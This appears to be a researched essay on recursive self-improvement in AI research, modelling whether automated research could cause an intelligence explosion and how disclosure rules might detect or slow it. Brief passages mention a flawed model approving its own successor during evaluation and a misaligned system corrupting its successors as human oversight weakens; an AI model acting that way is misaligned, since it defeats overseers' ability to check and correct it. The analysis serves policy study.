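# Recursive self-improvement in AI research and whether a transparency regime could prevent an intelligence explosion

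## What recursive self-improvement is and what a transparency regime would have to do

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) occurs when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. Researchers have speculated about it since the 1950s. It has become a practical matter because the companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, now use those models for much of their own research and programming. By August 2026, AI systems were completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

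If that share keeps growing, progress in AI could speed up sharply. The extreme case is usually called an intelligence explosion, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research. They think an explosion is possible but far from certain, and they first ask governments to find out what is happening inside the companies. A transparency regime, a set of rules on what AI developers must disclose about their research, would be one way to do that.

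### Good's argument and the name it acquired

The classic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good sketched a first version in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The version that people still quote is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It goes like this:

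1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. A better machine is also a better designer, so the step repeats. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

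*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) spells out the fourth step, which Good left implicit. This step is the weak one because it yields a series of improvements without fixing their size. Suppose the second machine is 10 points better than the first on some scale, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvements never stop, but their total never passes 20 points. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010 with his proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is an empirical claim that could be false. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something other than intelligence,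 such as data or compute (computing hardware and time on it).

Good's steps also leave out how long the process takes. Ord uses "generation time" for the time between one system and the successor it helps build. The same series of machines would be alarming if each generation took a week and fairly ordinary if each took ten years.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" probably comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was using it by 2001. He meant something narrower than today's automated research. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, cites the 2008 description "rewriting your own source code in RAM", meaning that a running program alters the algorithm it runs on. Companies now use existing models to help build a separate successor. Lermen thinks this difference changes some of the key consequences, and it surely matters for disclosure. A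 program that rewrites itself could pass through many versions before anyone noticed, whereas developing a successor takes a great many chips and goes through stages that a company can record.

Current usage is no more consistent. In a July 2026 note, METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, identified three uses of the term. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use "RSI" for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear. The third use requires full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) applies the term to a system that can design and develop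 its own successor without people.

These are different events, and they could be years apart. In the first sense, RSI has already begun. The second could happen while people still choose every research direction. The third could happen without any acceleration, if ideas ran out as fast as the number of automated researchers grew. A law that ordered a pause "when RSI begins" would therefore apply today, at some unknown later date, or perhaps never, depending on which meaning a court adopted. The METR note drops the term for technical purposes and instead uses "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

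The broad meaning of RSI is more useful for designing a disclosure rule, because measurement has to start long before people stop doing the work. Below, "RSI" therefore means any degree of the feedback, and "full RSI" means the case that needs no human work. "Intelligence explosion" still means years of progress in months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which Ord doubts anyone in the field literally expects. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet turned the years-in-months definition into a precise test.

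### How a frontier model is made

Work on a new model starts with researchers deciding which problem to attack and which change to the data, the training method or the model's design might help. People have kept more of their advantage over AI at this stage than at any other. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had led an investigation off course, showed its models only the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether their next step was better than the researcher's. Its best model of April 2026 beat the researcher 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

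Researchers then test the idea on small models, because full-sized trials cost too much, and look for signs that the gain will hold in full-sized ones. They write code, run it, read the results and try again, and AI systems are very good at this work. Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

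The training run produces the model. Large numbers of chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, in some cases for three months or more. This stage involves little human labour that AI could replace. Engineers keep the run going and repair faults, and AI can do that faster, but the chips still need months to adjust the weights. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, took about two hours to trace a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally have taken a person two to three days.

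In post-training, developers make the raw model useful by training it further on worked examples, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results. In mathematics and coding, models now attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed, so developers need fewer human examples. In biology, the feedback may have to come from slow and costly laboratory work.

Next, the company evaluates the model to find out what it can do and whether it is safe to use. AI systems can write the tests and grade the answers. Anthropic already has Claude judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. Removing people from this step deserves the most suspicion, because a flawed model could approve its own successor.

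The loop closes at internal deployment, when the company starts using its new model to help build the next one. This often happens before the new model's public release, or without one. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research at this stage without anyone outside noticing.

If AI took over most of these jobs, the work left to people would still limit how fast research could go. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old pace, the whole process would go at most ten times faster. This is already happening in a mild form at Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than the staff can review it and review has become the bottleneck.

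### Why software feeds back faster than hardware, and why speed is dangerous

AI can help improve both chips and the software that runs on them, but software improvements can feed into further AI research much sooner. A better chip design takes years to put into use, because the chips have to be manufactured and then housed in a data centre with a power supply. A better training method or a more efficient way to run a model only requires changing code, so the company can use the improved system almost immediately. This is why most of the worry concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed.

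Efficiency gains also enlarge the AI workforce directly, because a company that learns to run the same model with half the computation can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce one company could already sustain. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction. This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computation to run than today's systems do. The estimate also measures labour rather than discoveries, which would come more slowly if 20 million researchers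 had to wait for time on the same stock of chips to run their experiments.

Software improvements also feed back at different rates. A more efficient way to run a model helps the same day, while a new base model helps only after its training run. All of them leave little to see from outside, unlike chip factories and data centres, which are conspicuous. Anyone who wants to watch for a software-driven explosion therefore has to look inside the company.

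Chan and colleagues see three dangers in speed itself. First, society would have less time to adapt, and AI may help threats more than defences. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer each dose of vaccine. Second, human oversight would weaken, because people who no longer do the research lose the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems, and a misaligned system (one with aims its makers did not intend) could corrupt its successors. Third, checks on power could erode, since they work only while no government, company or faction can vastly outthink the others. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might strike first. Ord adds that bigger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm caused by moderately capable systems.

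Even the fastest possible progress in AI research need not change the rest of the world equally fast. AI may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, and physical experiments and supply chains take time however intelligent the AI is. The dangers would remain, but AI could also speed up safety research, and an intelligence explosion would bring forward medical cures and other benefits that a delay would postpone.

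### What disclosure could do about it

Four choices define a transparency regime. The first is what developers disclose. It could be a few numbers, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems make, or the split of spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. It could also include incident reports, or algorithmic insights, the methods that make training and running AI more efficient. The second is who receives the information, which could be a regulator, accredited auditors, rival companies or everyone. The AI 2040 plan is at the most open extreme and would make nearly all frontier research public immediately. The third is how soon developers disclose it. A quarterly report would be adequate if a new generation of AI took a year to arrive, but nearly useless if it took a month. The fourth is who checks the information. A company could vouch for its own figures, or outsiders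 could test them, perhaps while working on site, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

A transparency regime could slow recursive self-improvement in four ways. The simplest is by detecting acceleration, which would require comparable figures from every frontier company, collected often enough to show research speeding up. Each company can already track its own figures, but those that companies now volunteer are too incomplete and inconsistent for anyone to combine.

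Detection is useful only if people with the power to act learn of it in time, so a transparency regime would also have to inform them. They might be regulators, legislators, a company's own board or a foreign government. It helps greatly if they have chosen a trigger beforehand, meaning a measured level at which a stated action, such as an audit or a pause, must follow.

Disclosure could also reduce what companies gain by racing. Much of the reward for automating research first is a lead that rivals cannot match, and that lead is worth less if rivals soon see how it was won. In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a related proposal, reproduced in Willison (2026), under which the company with the top-ranked model agrees not to use it for frontier research and everyone else gets access to it. Howard reasoned that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That doesn't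 seem to follow, because a company just behind could use the best model to overtake the leader. The frontier would then advance, though with more companies close to it.

Finally, disclosure could let parties verify limits they have agreed on. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Without verification, each developer has to fear that another will continue in secret and take the lead. This use of disclosure requires much stronger verification than the other three because, as Anthropic points out, a training run is much easier to conceal than a missile silo.

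Only the change in incentives could work without a further decision by someone in authority. The other three give information to whoever sets or enforces a limit, so they don't slow AI research if there is no limit.

How well any of this works depends on which of three aims it serves, and people tend to confuse them. Preventing an intelligence explosion means the acceleration never takes hold. A ban on certain approaches to RSI, which Ord lists among the possible restrictions, would serve that aim. Slowing one means the same advances arrive over, say, five years instead of six months. For this, Ord lists monthly limits on capability growth and enforced pauses. Containing one means progress is fast but its reach is limited. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping automated research systems on networks with no outside connection, so that neither the systems nor the model weights get out.

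A disclosure rule can help with one aim and hurt another. Publishing new algorithms immediately might slow an explosion by removing the leader's reason to hurry, but it would also make the explosion harder to contain by giving the methods to anyone with enough chips. Confidential reports to a regulator carry less of that risk but don't reduce the incentive to race. Prevention is the hardest of the three aims to time, because anyone attempting it has to act before the acceleration shows up in any figures, based on an estimate of whether the self-improvement loop would sustain itself once AI did all the research.

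## Estimating whether automated AI research would speed itself up

Most estimates of a software-driven intelligence explosion use an equation from economics that relates research effort to progress. In farming, drug development and computer hardware, steady progress has taken more and more researchers, because people make the easy discoveries first. AI research faces the same problem, but fully automated research would also produce its own researchers. Progress would then speed up only if the automated workforce grew fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The returns to research effort (r) measure that balance. Published estimates of r range from below to above the value at which progress starts to accelerate.

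### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use this version:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is software quality. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same performance, A has tripled.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is effective research labour, meaning human researchers plus AI systems counted as the number of human researchers they would replace.
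- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as A rises.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire, but full automation makes E depend on A. If A measures inference efficiency, which is how much work a company gets out of a trained model per unit of compute, doubling A lets the company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. So E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the stock of chips. If A instead measures training efficiency, doubling it gives the company better automated researchers rather than more of them.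 To keep E = kA in this case, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, which they admit is questionable.

Putting kA in place of E gives:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (kA)^λ = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Acceleration means that the percentage growth rate rises, so divide both sides by A:

(1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate goes up as A goes up only if λ is greater than β. With r defined as λ/β, that condition is r > 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, but the threshold is 1 either way.)

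If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time. As long as r stays above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Even if r is below 1, automation could enlarge the research workforce enough to bring a large burst of progress before diminishing returns slowed it. OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, while frontier companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues add that efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, an expansion that took the American research workforce seven decades. But the starting size of the workforce affects only k, so it changes how fast growth is at first but not whether growth then speeds up.

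### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

To estimate how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress alone takes to double training efficiency. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on.

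For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. For comparison, here are the same nine doublings with r at exactly 1, and with the two exponents swapped so that r is 0.72:

| | r = 0.72 | r = 1 | r = 1.39 |
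|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 13 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 39 months | 4.5 months | 2 weeks |
| All nine | 12.5 years | 3.4 years | 17 months |

The 17-month estimate depends on more than r, because the speed of the acceleration is determined by the difference between λ and β, not their ratio. A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas the usual theory caps λ at 1. If λ is 1 and β falls in proportion, r stays at 1.39 but reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months.

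Under the same formula, the doublings become so short that A reaches infinity after about 19 months, two months after the tenfold mark. Physical limits on computation must push r below 1 before then, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible first. So only the early doublings are worth taking seriously as a forecast, and even they depend on r being above 1.

### Where the estimates of r come from

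The averages in that example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting the papers published each year in each subfield, using a public database called OpenAlex. (Chan and colleagues describe the input as the number of unique authors, but the original describes papers.) Their measure of progress came from existing estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given performance had fallen. Those estimates give only an average rate for each subfield, not a yearly series, so Ho and Whitfill used a Bayesian method that starts from loose assumptions and reports a range of plausible values.

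For language models, the estimate of r was 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it was 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, it was about 1.2, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.71. Doubling the research input raises software quality by 30% at the bottom of that last interval and more than sixfold at the top.

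Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Each year, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across language models roughly tripled. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input and staff for the rest, r is about 0.96. This method avoids counting papers, but it ignores what OpenAI learned from outside researchers.

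Other estimates vary similarly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values between 0.8 and 4. The lowest, 0.83, is for computer chess, where the data are unusually good because chess programs have had ratings for decades. Chess is one narrow field, but its low estimate is a reason to be slightly less confident in the higher estimates from fields with worse data.

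### How far to trust the estimates

Some of the errors probably make r look too low. Counting papers in one subfield misses ideas from others, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe much to work on computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside companies, so including it in the OpenAI calculation would lower the measured growth in inputs and raise r. Most estimates also cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and leave out gains from post-training and from better tools for models to use. And Ho and Whitfill assume that software has improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may have sped up progress.

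The most serious error probably makes r look too high. All of these estimates for modern AI come from years when compute grew enormously, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more chips. Some algorithms only become worthwhile at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

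They illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there aren't enough chips to make use of the better algorithms. Anyone who had only seen A and T grow together would have credited algorithms with steady gains and expected those gains to continue.

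Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason this might matter less than it seems. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic labs already do. That is plausible, but none of the estimates for modern AI come from a period when the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed, as it would in a software-driven explosion. If the compute available for experiments stayed fixed too, one standard assumption about how labour and compute combine would cut each of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to a third of its value, which puts them all below 1.

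The equation may also fail at such high speeds. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. If a company suddenly went from 5,000 researchers to 20 million, it would have 4,000 times the labour, and with λ at 1.40 the equation implies that it would progress about 110,000 times faster. Its software quality would double every two minutes, less time than most experiments take. The 17-month example avoids this result only because it assumes that progress starts at today's pace.

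The equation doesn't limit how much research people or machines can do in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that a second research team adds to progress only if it finds different useful work to do, since repeating a discovery adds almost nothing. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version of the equation in which current software quality restricts how much a sudden influx of researchers can add. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate. Such a limit would mostly flatten the initial jump and wouldn't by itself show that r is below 1.

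### Whether the loop is already sustaining itself

Everything so far assumes that AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and look for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning acceleration that can continue without growth in outside inputs. According to Chan and colleagues, a software-driven intelligence explosion requires this kind of acceleration. But a company could reach it while people still did much of the work, and the acceleration might be mild.

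The loop in their model has three links:

1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient.
2. More efficient algorithms make models more capable.
3. More capable models add to research effort.

Each link has a strength, which is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three strengths is greater than 1. The strength of the first link is r. Under full automation with E = kA, the product of the other two is 1, so the condition is again r > 1.

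For the first link they use a value of 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. For the second they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and get about 6.5. The third link then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if upgrading to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

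Nobody has measured that directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9% a point, well below 15%. The true figure is probably lower, since staff likely overestimate the help they get and their labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent gains have probably been larger than early ones.

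The gap between 9% and 15% is also uncertain. One of the paper's several estimates of algorithmic progress covers all of software, not just pretraining, and is tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. An adjustment in the other direction is equally defensible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right. The calculation is useful for organising the evidence, but it can't yet establish whether the loop has passed the threshold.

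A real acceleration could also fade. Suppose training spends half its compute on a process that AI can make more efficient and half on one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for the first, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. A METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, provides some evidence of such a spurt. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from spending on human labour. This counts against E = kA, because it suggests that adding AI labour isn't always equivalent to adding researchers.

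The acceleration could also be narrow. AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms, which is enough to sustain the loop, without getting much better at most other work in the economy. AI research could then advance rapidly with little sign of it in economic statistics.

### Loops through chips and the wider economy

AI can feed back into hardware as well as software, because it can help design better chips and the money it earns can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these feedback loops in one economic model. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop does. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors sends output to infinity within six years.

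If automation spread evenly across the economy, their threshold would be only 13% of tasks. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by the same four economists, attributes the low figure to computer hardware, where progress has run into diminishing returns much more slowly than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research therefore does about ten times as much for explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods. The 13% figure also depends on the tasks only people can do never holding everything else back. If they did, each additional AI worker would add less than the one before, and growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. Just above the threshold, the explosion could take many decades.

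These numbers depend too heavily on their assumptions to use as forecasts, but the model suggests that a low r for software would not necessarily rule out continued acceleration. If r were 0.9, an explosion driven by software alone would die out, but faster chip design and more spending on chips might still keep progress accelerating. That acceleration would be slower and would require factories and data centres, which outsiders can see.

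### More researchers or better ones

The standard equation treats any doubling of A as a doubling of the research workforce. This is correct for inference efficiency, which lets a company run more copies of a model. But the estimates of r for AI are based on training efficiency, and nobody knows whether the two respond to research in the same way.

The number of AI researchers and their ability aren't interchangeable. Ho and Whitfill say that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably change very little. When A measures efficiency, Ord calls what the equation describes a "labour explosion". He treats it as a lower bound, because AI could also spend its effort on becoming more intelligent. If one brilliant researcher can make discoveries that no number of mediocre ones could, gains in ability are worth more than the equation implies.

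Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, deals with this by splitting A in two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, automated work takes very little compute, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the automated workforce doesn't grow. An explosion requires both to improve, so there are two versions of r, and the lower one determines whether an explosion happens.

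The efficiency returns are close to the threshold. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep the process going.

Returns to capability look much stronger. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. By METR's figures, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the variation in task lengths to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. Attributing just under half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute gives capability returns of 3.45. This estimate is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests, because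 it assumes that research tasks resemble METR's test tasks and that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.

The inputs to both numbers are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges that the published evidence supports. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli notes that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion even when both returns are above 1. An explosion driven by software alone therefore seems slightly less likely than not, though the evidence is much too thin to dismiss one.

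Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

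## Checking what could hold the loop back

Even if r is above 1, bottlenecks could slow fully automated research. Chan and colleagues name four possible ones: compute for experiments, training data, tasks that AI can't do, and processes that take a long time whoever runs them. There is less evidence on each of these than on r, and most of the evidence that would settle the matter is in company records.

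### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If automation multiplies the number of researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed, each researcher can run fewer experiments. Researchers with time to spare can make up for some of this by choosing their experiments more carefully and trying more ideas at small scale, but people disagree about how much.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimising its costs will use about σ% more compute per employee. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Suppose the two start out equally important and a company gets 100 times as many researchers on the same chips.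 Its research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, research effort almost doubles, and adding more researchers would never take it past double.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what σ means for a software-driven explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, for example above 3 if compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and progress can't keep accelerating however many researchers a company runs. The only exception is if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

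One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If compute and labour are substitutes, companies should have shifted their spending towards compute, and they did. Measured this way, σ is 2.58, so a fixed stock of chips wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

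But frontier models also grew much larger over the same decade, and an experiment probably has to be near their size to reveal much about them. Whitfill and Wu's alternative version therefore counts near-frontier experiments, by dividing a company's research compute by the compute in its training runs. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because frontier models grew faster than computation got cheaper. Companies still put a growing share of their spending into compute. Buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on something as its price rises usually can't replace it with something else, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

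Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and every year. This most weakens the estimate that accounts for experiments, because a constant ratio implies that each company ran the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. The 2.58 estimate also depends on the choice of data and prices. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, slightly on the complements side, if compute prices are calculated another way. Accounting for the size of training runs also changed the answer, which shouldn't happen if only raw compute matters.

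Much depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. If they do, better algorithms won't remove the compute bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-sized runs by the same proportion. A company with a fixed stock of chips could keep running about as many near-frontier experiments as it does now, so progress would continue but not accelerate.

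If small experiments are enough, researchers can run far more of them on the same chips. They already use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small models that predict how larger ones will perform. But small experiments can miss methods like the transformer, whose benefits appear mostly at large scale. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments doesn't change the outcome, which implies that AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as the loop went on to change it. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve extrapolation, but say the data to settle the question don't yet exist.

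A company could also ease the shortage for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and ten brought up this trade-off. One thought that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A company can only make this shift once, but it could greatly increase research compute without new chips. Outsiders might notice only that the company had stopped releasing its best models.

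### Data

The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028, according to a projection that Chan and colleagues cite. Experts can write worked examples instead, but they may have little to teach a model that is better than they are. Companies have largely got around this problem in mathematics and coding by checking models' answers automatically, but when an AI system designs drugs or runs a business, the results may take months to arrive and may be ambiguous.

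AI research mostly gives quick feedback. An agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the resulting model is better. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that pretraining already has an automatic measure of progress, which is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Another measure might be how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. One critic objected that most of the work is inventing a measure that a model can't game. Patel answers that methods developed for one narrow measure often turn out to be general. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it now produces essays and images.

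Patel also worked with a Princeton student, Jerry Han, to compare public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic text. Both tasks require only machine learning expertise, so automated AI researchers could presumably do them. This is a good reason to doubt that data would stop the loop, but it covers only pretraining. Companies have relied more on human experts in the later stages of training.

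In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is more doubtful about a loop that feeds on its own output. AI agents working together are usually copies of one model, so their ideas converge. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. To keep improving, the loop would need varied input, which someone or something has to supply. Salvaggio also notes that training on automatically checkable answers explains much of the recent progress, and that we can infer little from this progress about abilities that no program can grade.

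A shortage of data outside AI research would probably do more to narrow an explosion than to prevent one. Even a narrow explosion could leave the companies with very powerful systems for programming and hacking.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates how far the work left to people limits the pace, using a formula from computer design called Amdahl's law:

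Maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and S is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could speed up the whole job by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f).

In August 2026, for example, AI systems led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work. If that work used to take 26% of the total time, and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also speeds up much of the work that people lead. The maximum speedup rises steeply as automation approaches 100%. It is 10 times at 90% automation and 100 times at 99%, so automating the last few tasks raises the limit more than automating all the earlier ones.

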